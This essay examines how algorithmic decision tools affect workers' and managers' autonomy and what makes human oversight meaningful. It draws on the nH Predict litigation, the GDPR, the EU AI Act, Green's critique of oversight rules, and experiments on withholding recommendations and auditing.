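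Athey and colleagues conclude from this that a company that needs its manager's effort may prefer a tool that is less reliable than it could be, or one biased towards options she dislikes, so that she works to avoid them. They call the biased kind "antagonistic AI". The manager would keep formal authority and a good deal of real authority, but her employer would have set up her tools to provoke her. Even if this is profitable, and so efficient in an economist's sense, many philosophers would call it manipulation if she didn't know about it.

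In the model, a manager loses real authority only when she doesn't know the answer, because anyone who knows it acts on it. The manager who fears blame knows the answer but still follows the recommendation, so more information wouldn't help her.

### Control, and people who ignore it

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how algorithms change the way employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers. According to the review, employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting what they see and recommending what they do, to evaluate them by recording and rating their behaviour, and to discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. Ordinary hiring software does several of these things to the manager who uses it. The shortlist restricts which applicants she sees, the ranking recommends whom to choose, and the override log records when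 she rejects a recommendation. Her superiors can therefore use the software to assess her, although she thinks of it as a tool for assessing applicants.

The review calls workers' resistance "algoactivism". Workers may ignore or game a system, organise with colleagues, argue against the system in public, or sue. Much of this research concerns drivers and other platform workers, whose apps can cut off their income immediately. Professionals can often resist more quietly.

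For *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), Angèle Christin observed and compared newsrooms that had software for tracking readers and criminal courts that had risk scores for defendants. In both, she found a gap between what the tools were meant to do and what people did with them. Journalists and legal professionals stalled, manipulated the numbers or criticised the tools openly, and often kept working much as before.

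Observation of this kind can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that installing a tool doesn't by itself transfer authority to it. A judge who never looks at the score keeps all her discretion, whatever her court's policy says. That may not be good for defendants, since Angelova and colleagues estimate that nine in ten judges do worse than the algorithm when they overrule it.

Senior managers also describe themselves as firmly in charge. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis, in *Dancing with the algorithm*, analysed what they call 122 in-depth interviews with top managers and executives of large Italian organisations, though the respondents answered the ten open questions in writing and by e-mail. They reported limiting which questions AI may address, withholding some of the company's knowledge from it, recording why they overrode it and keeping strategic decisions for people. One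 said of an AI's suggestions: "Sometimes we ignore its suggestions—not because they’re wrong, but because they’re misaligned." Another thought autonomy was less about rejecting the output than about understanding why one agreed with it.

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis conclude that autonomy is something managers do, and that it changes from one stage of a decision to the next. Managers exercise control when they choose the data, when they interpret the results, and when they commit to a decision. This idea is useful because a manager who keeps the final choice may have lost control much earlier, when someone else decided what the software would measure.

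The answers are weak evidence that managers actually keep control. About one in ten of the 1,256 managers invited took part, and nearly nine in ten of these described their experience with AI as advanced. People in senior posts have an incentive to present their decisions as their own, and the study did not compare their answers with records of what they did. It is better read as a list of ways managers try to stay in control.

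### The nH Predict case

Employees lower in the hierarchy have less room to ignore a tool, especially if their targets depend on it. The clearest public example is nH Predict, software from NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It predicts how long an older patient leaving hospital will need in a nursing home by comparing the patient with six million others in a database. The patients are insured through Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people.

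Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated the software in 2023, in articles that appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They reported that case managers at NaviHealth gathered the records, ran the software and decided whether to press for more care or recommend that payment stop. A physician reviewer then made the final decision. Formally, both the case manager and the physician could disagree with the software's prediction.

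STAT obtained internal documents that set a 2023 target for case managers to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) adds that the margin was previously 3%. Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when a patient qualified for the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her for missing performance goals.

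Such a target would leave the case manager little discretion. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to a caseload of 30 such patients, with predicted stays totalling 510 days, she could add about five days in total, or about fifteen at 3%. In testimony quoted by STAT, an association of nursing homes described a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but whose prescribed intravenous medicine would run for about 16 days beyond that. Covering those extra days would take about three times what a 1% target allows for the whole caseload.

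Some staff still objected, without success. In 2021, employees complained in internal messages that reviewers had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn’t necessarily reading and looking at everything we’re doing." If so, the reviewer hardly used their formal authority, while the case managers who had the information had no authority. Several former employees said they found the predictions useful but blamed how the company applied them.

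The company told STAT that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the tool is a guide for families and providers. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He allowed two claims to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software made them instead. The case depends on something close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction, because the company can show that physicians had the right to decide, and the plaintiffs want to show that physicians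 didn't actually decide.

The complaint also alleges that employees had to follow the software's "rigid criteria" or lose their jobs. Judge Tunheim repeated this allegation, which he had to assume was true at that stage. UnitedHealth Group denies it in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4. No court has found that staff faced such threats, or that the software decided anyone's coverage.

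Evidence about the staff may come out before a trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9 requires the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The court deferred the question of whether the software determines coverage. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and the software. The timing suggests a link, but NaviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the timing doesn't show which of them was responsible for the increase.

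*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the widely reported 90% error rate for nH Predict to the lawsuit's complaint. According to the complaint, about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients denied coverage, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because nobody reviewed the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate across all denials.

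The plaintiffs represent only themselves so far, because the court hasn't certified a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Magistrate Judge Elkins, 2026) gives them until December 31, 2026 to request certification and sets December 6, 2027 as the approximate date by which the case should be ready for trial.

### When a tool gives a junior employee more to decide

If former NaviHealth employees are right, the company used a prediction to take decisions away from its junior staff. The same kind of software can do the opposite. Suppose a junior recruiter used to sort forty applications and pass them all to the hiring manager, who decided whom to see. The company now trusts the scores enough to let the recruiter invite anyone above 70 without asking. The manager decides on those between 50 and 70, and the software rejects the rest:

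| Who decides | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior recruiter | 0 | 12 |
| Hiring manager | 40 | 8 |
| The software's rule | 0 | 20 |

The recruiter might now rate her autonomy at 4 instead of 2, and the manager might rate hers at 4 instead of 6. Their average is 4 before and after, so a staff survey that reported only averages would show no change.

Research on older technology suggests that it commonly increases autonomy in some cases and reduces it in others. Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) studied manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers and production workers tended to have more autonomy where software gave them information, and less where networks made it easier to communicate with headquarters. A plausible explanation is that junior employees who can look something up no longer need to ask their superiors, whereas easier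 communication often means they are required to ask. These findings are correlations, and firms that trust their workers may also be more likely to buy them better software. Current tools often both inform workers and report to headquarters. For example, a program that gives a recruiter a candidate's score may also tell head office what she did with it.

The recruiter's new discretion may also be more limited than it looks. If everyone expects her to invite all twelve applicants above the line, she is carrying out the software's decisions. Even if she is free to turn some down, head office can halve her cases by raising the line from 70 to 80. Head office may have gained the most real authority, even though it doesn't decide on individual applicants.

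### Where the two traditions disagree

A philosopher and an organisational researcher could disagree about whether the same employee is autonomous. Suppose a nurse helped to write a strict protocol for giving a dangerous drug, and follows it exactly because she has seen what happens when people improvise. She has almost no job autonomy over method, but on nearly any philosophical account she is acting on her own values, and she would also count as autonomous under self-determination theory.

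The unaware manager is the reverse case. She can invite anyone on the list, her superiors never interfere, and she would rate her job autonomy as high. The philosophers who look at how a preference arose may still say that her choice of applicant wasn't fully her own. Asking her how much her job lets her decide would not reveal this, because she would truthfully answer "a lot".

Case managers like those STAT described fare badly in both traditions, but for different reasons. An organisational researcher would note that they had little control over outcomes and none over the standard by which the company judged them. A philosopher would add that their judgement was still their own. "I’m not an advocate, I’m just a moneymaker for this company," Lynch said of her time there. She could say this because she hadn't come to see patients in terms of the target. A colleague who did see them that way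 would have the same job autonomy as Lynch and probably less distress, but on most philosophical accounts she would have lost more personal autonomy.

The two traditions also value autonomy for different reasons. Researchers on job design value discretion mainly because it tends to make people more satisfied and motivated, and economists value it when it lets the people who know most decide. On either view, an employer may reduce it for a good enough reason, and a manager who decides badly has no special claim to keep deciding. Philosophers usually think autonomy matters for the person's own sake, so better hiring wouldn't by itself excuse deceiving the manager about how her software works.

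A company can therefore improve matters by one standard and worsen them by the other. Suppose its hiring software pre-selects "reject" and managers rarely change it. The company then removes this default and announces that nobody may hire an applicant below the cutoff without head office's permission. Managers would probably rate their job autonomy lower, but they would know for the first time which rejections were their own decisions and which were required by head office's rule.

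## What makes the right to overrule a tool real

An organisation can give its staff the formal right to disagree with a tool by adding a button to the screen. Whether they can use that right to improve decisions depends on five conditions:

| Condition | What the person needs | How it can be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The facts that might show the tool to be wrong | The screen shows a score but not the file behind it |
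| Competence | Enough knowledge of the work, and of the tool's weak points, to judge those facts | Nobody has told her which cases the tool handles badly |
| Time | A chance to examine the case before the decision takes effect | Her quota allows only a glance |
| Authority | A decision that stands once she has made it | Her boss reverses or forbids overrides |
| Freedom from one-sided penalties | Similar consequences for agreeing and disagreeing | Only overrides need a written defence |

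People may suspect that a tool is wrong but leave its answer in place because they lack the time or authority to change it, or would be penalised for doing so. Even when they can change the answer, they are unlikely to improve it if they lack information or competence.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a slightly different list in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025): a means to intervene, relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer tries to prevent unfair or harmful results. The five conditions above leave out intentions because they describe only what a person is able to do. But intentions matter in practice. The EDPS cites field experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received advice either from a tool designed to reduce bias or from one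 without that design. They were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

Several of the conditions for a real right to overrule can be missing at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different amounts of help. Advisers could change a person's group, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The screen also made it hard to check a result against the person's circumstances. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Better training alone would have done little to help advisers whose managers had banned overrides.

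### A reviewer with two minutes per case

Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office checks claims after software has recommended paying or refusing each one. She works seven hours a day and has two minutes per claim, so she has to clear 210 claims a day. Her "reject" button works, and nobody reverses her decisions. But she has to write a justification only when she rejects a recommendation, and writing it takes six minutes.

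A glance at a claim takes one minute, and reading the file properly takes twelve. Suppose a third of the recommendations are wrong, and that she spots every error in the files she reads but none at a glance. Each file she reads then takes fourteen minutes on average, because one in three also needs a justification. She can read 16 files a day and glance at the other 194:

16 × 14 + 194 × 1 = 418 minutes

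She rejects about five recommendations and leaves about 65 wrong ones in place. Her override rate of 2.5% makes the tool look excellent.

This reviewer has the authority and competence to overrule the tool, and the information she needs is in the files, but she doesn't have time to use most of it. The justification rule also discourages her from overruling the tool, because each time she finds an error, acting on it takes six minutes longer than ignoring it.

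Giving a reviewer more to read wouldn't help her overrule a tool. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take a reviewer half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. AI agents carry out whole tasks, so their logs are longer than those of most decision-support tools, but a long explanation of a benefits score would create the same problem on a smaller scale.

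If she checks only whether each answer looks plausible, she can miss faulty reasoning, as Passi and Singh show. In the biology laboratory they observed, an agent had to average the walking speeds of several fruit flies. It used the speed of just one fly, which happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. A researcher found the mistake only by going through the steps. A benefits tool could likewise have a bad reason for refusing a claim that should be refused, and then refuse a valid claim for the same reason.

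Passi and Singh argue that to oversee a system effectively, people need to understand it, observe what it does, have control over it and intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders had concentrated on intervention, with features such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and had done less to help users know when to use them.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions about people that are based "solely" on automated processing. Regulators have rejected a literal reading, under which a single human click would exempt a decision. European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and Britain's Information Commissioner said in 2020 that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22.

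Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds three elements in official accounts of "meaningful" oversight. The reviewer must be able to overrule the tool, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the tool. None of these elements covers penalties, and a reviewer can't weigh all the relevant information in two minutes.

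The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A vendor in Europe therefore can't rely only on the kind of argument Workday is making in California, that the customer's staff made the final decision.

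The judgment doesn't specify how strongly is too strongly. A regulator that treated a 95% acceptance rate as proof of rubber-stamping would wrongly flag the manager who sensibly overruled her software only about former temps. Her company might then encourage her to add pointless overrides.

Britain has since put a version of the test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act sets tighter limits where sensitive data is involved, but it allows most solely automated decisions, provided that people can find out about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. For most decisions, the test therefore determines which safeguards apply, not whether the organisation may automate.

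Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand their limits, monitor them and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act also requires organisations using the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but penalties are not on the list.

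Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people had been trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much emphasis on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The vendor can show the benefits reviewer a warning on her screen, but her employer sets the quota that limits how long she can spend checking each case.

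Most of these AI Act duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page gives July 27, 2026 as the date the amendments came into force. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, sets out the new timetable. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

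| Rule | What it asks for | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Applies |
| British data law | Safeguards where there is no meaningful human involvement | Applies |
| AI Act, training of staff | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form than before July |
| AI Act, oversight of high-risk tools for hiring, credit and benefits | Design that lets people understand and overrule the tool | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
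| AI Act, oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | The same | Applies from August 2, 2028 |

The European Union weakened the duty to train staff by replacing an obligation to "ensure" AI literacy with one to take measures that support it. The privacy rules protect the person whose claim or application is under review, but they don't entitle the reviewer to more time or settle whether anyone can sue her.

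### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven required meaningful involvement. His argument against relying on such rules runs roughly like this:

1. Governments allow risky tools on the condition that people oversee them.
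2. People can't reliably correct the tools' mistakes.
3. So the condition makes risky tools look acceptable without making them safe.
4. It also shifts the blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it.

Green supports the second premise with studies in which people followed bad advice, overrode good advice and found it hard to tell the two apart. London police, for example, judged a live facial-recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. The task is also hard because agencies ask staff to check the predictions of a tool that was bought for predicting better than they do.

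*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the third step. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentences if it isn't allowed to change any. He argues that if the court doubted the score was good enough to influence a sentence, it should have barred judges from consulting it.

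Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief both blamed the officers, and the chief called the investigation sloppy. Yet by Green's account, the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to use such an unreliable system.

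*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) gives some support to the idea that oversight makes people accept a tool without making it better. In an online experiment, 292 people doing a prediction task chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust its advice made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose it. But they were less likely to intervene when the advice was least accurate, and their final decisions were less accurate than if they had fully delegated the task. The participants were not professionals, and a specialist with private information might have made better adjustments.

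The second premise is too strong if it means that people can't correct a tool under any conditions. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a software fault had distorted, an exception Green acknowledges, and about one judge in ten did better than the bail algorithm when overruling it. Many reviewers work under conditions like those in the benefits office, and their failures under those conditions don't show how they would do with twelve minutes per file and no penalty for disagreeing. But better conditions may not be enough. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a survey of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together, and the combination did best in only 16 of them.

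The case for Green's third and fourth steps holds even if people review a tool's output well. A reviewer who caught every factual error still couldn't correct a tool whose purpose was unjust, and her good work would make the tool harder to criticise. Green therefore wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, using experiments to show that people can oversee it, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council does for surveillance technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. This would delay useful tools along with harmful ones, and a busy council could approve a report without scrutinising it, as easily as a reviewer can with a claim.

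In their recent reports, the EDPS and Passi and Singh agree with much of this but focus more on repairing oversight. The EDPS says that human review can't make up for a defective system, and that organisations should presume a process is automated if staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations. Passi and Singh want organisations that use AI agents to specify who can halt the agents, and to give those people time, training and staff. These proposals are compatible with Green's, since an agency could make the five conditions part of the case for adopting a tool.

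### Getting an independent judgement

A reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may never form a view of her own. The most direct remedy is to have her record a judgement before the answer appears, which Green lists as a promising method. She has to read the file to do this, though, so the benefits reviewer could do it for only about 16 claims a day. She would also have to choose those claims without using the tool to find doubtful ones, and she may stick to her first judgement after seeing the tool's answer.

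The EDPS also discusses having two people judge a case separately. This roughly doubles labour costs, and each person may take less care if she expects the other to catch mistakes.

Software can interrupt the routine of a reviewer who has the time but has stopped paying attention. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people wait for the advice, ask for it or decide before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with showing only an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Staff who dislike a prompt may soon learn to click through it.

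Airports use a stronger test. Their X-ray software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. A benefits office could similarly plant invented claims with wrong recommendations. If it planted 100 over a month, a reviewer who read 16 files in 210 would catch about eight. The office would learn far more from that figure than from her 2.5% override rate. It would have to write convincing cases and keep them out of the payment system, and reviewers might resent the test if their boss used the results to punish them for the effects of a quota he had set.

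Explanations can give staff information they lack and still lead to worse decisions. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When the software's recommendation was wrong, a simple, easily understood explanation made their choices worse. Showing staff examples of the tool's failures looks more useful, since the EDPS cites research in which such training reduced automation bias. The training takes staff away from their cases and has to be repeated when the vendor changes the tool.

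### Recommending less, or nothing

An organisation can also show a prediction without a recommendation. The reviewer then has to weigh the consequences herself, and the log can't show that she went against advice. But two reviewers may treat the same 40% risk differently, which is unfair to claimants, and a reviewer who decides leniently has no recommendation to point to in her defence. A prediction alone also influences people to some extent. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

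Strategic withholding means deliberately giving recommendations in only some cases. For example, a hiring manager may judge former temps better than her software does. If the software gives no recommendation on them, she has to decide for herself, and she can't be penalised for overruling it and being wrong. It can still provide recommendations on everyone else.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in an online experiment with 1,083 people, each of whom decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants saw which job each applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type (A to E), and the software had only the type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% for communications. Someone who knew only the job could get 76% of decisions right, the same as the software alone.

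The researchers compared ordinary recommendations with ones tailored to what participants already knew. For example, the ordinary software recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of them were good. But the share was that high only because of the engineers, whom participants would know to hire anyway. Among the sales and communications applicants, fewer than half of the type Es were good, so the tailored software recommended rejecting type E. Each kind of software also had a version that gave no recommendation for types B and C, where the right answer depended more on the job.

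| Software | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Ordinary, sometimes silent | Reject | Silent | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Tailored | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Tailored, sometimes silent | Reject | Silent | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

Withholding some recommendations improved results with the ordinary software by 2.6 percentage points. With the tailored software, it made only a small difference that could easily be chance. The best result came from software that always made a recommendation. In theory, a perfect reasoner using the tailored software that withheld some recommendations would have made only one mistake in 25. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that real participants found this version too complicated.

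The tailored software would have made more mistakes than the ordinary version if nobody had overruled it, but it led to better decisions because people did, especially for engineers. They departed from 25.6% of its recommendations, compared with 19.7% of the ordinary software's. A company that chose software by accuracy alone, or by how seldom managers overrode it, would have picked the version that led to worse decisions.

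The experiment already met several of the five conditions. Participants had a chart of the whole applicant pool, knew exactly which information the software lacked, and faced no penalty from a boss for overriding it. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question about their own software wrong. The results were stronger among those who answered every question correctly, so a company would have to train its managers to use such a tool. If managers feared overriding it, they would reject good type E engineers on its advice, and the tailored software could do more harm than the ordinary software.

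A company also seldom knows what its managers know. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest collecting decisions that managers made without advice, learning where the managers tend to go wrong, and recommending the opposite decision in those cases. To do this, the company needs a period without the tool and a way to find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Justifying agreement as well as disagreement

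If the benefits reviewer has to justify rejecting the software's advice but not accepting it, she is penalised for disagreeing. The office could try to remove that penalty by making her justify both, but she would then have no time to read any file properly and find reasons to disagree. Even a one-minute note on each of 210 claims would take three and a half hours, and glancing at the claims would take the other three and a half hours of her day.

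The office could instead choose five of her decisions at random each day and ask her to justify them, whether or not she agreed with the software. That would take thirty minutes, about as long as she now spends defending her five rejections, so she could still read 16 files. She would no longer save time by accepting advice she knew was wrong. She would have only glanced at most of the chosen claims, and if she was honest she would write that she hadn't had time to read them, which her employer might not like. The office would also lose the written reasons for most overrides, which it might need if a claimant appealed.

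Removing penalties also protects people who override badly. The merchants at the car-parts retailer reduced profits by overriding the tool, so an employer has a legitimate reason to monitor overrides. It can do that without making it riskier for staff to disagree with the tool than to agree if it also checks decisions to follow the tool.

### Auditing accepted and overridden advice

In a month of 20 working days, the benefits reviewer handles 4,200 claims and rejects the software's advice on a little over 100. An audit of those rejections would find that she was right every time, because in this example she rejects advice only after reading the file. A random sample of 50 claims on which she accepted the advice would contain about 16 errors. Auditing only the rejections would therefore miss nearly all the errors.

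The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how far staff depend on a tool. The rate at which staff agree with the tool isn't enough to judge this, so auditors need to reread the files, preferably without seeing the tool's answer or the reviewer's. At twelve minutes each, 50 files would take ten hours. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the tool is unsure. The audit would come too late for anyone whose benefits had already stopped, and claimants outside the sample would get no correction unless the office looked for similar errors in their files.

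Once an audit has shown what two-minute reviews miss, the office has to decide whether to pay for better ones. At fourteen minutes per claim, including justifications, one reviewer can handle 30 claims a day, so the office would need seven reviewers for 210. If it can afford only one, it could give her 30 claims to examine properly and admit that the software decides the other 180. Those 180 would then clearly fall under Article 22, and the office would need a legal basis for automating them. Those claimants would at least know that nobody had read their files, and the reviewer would be responsible only for the 30 she had read.
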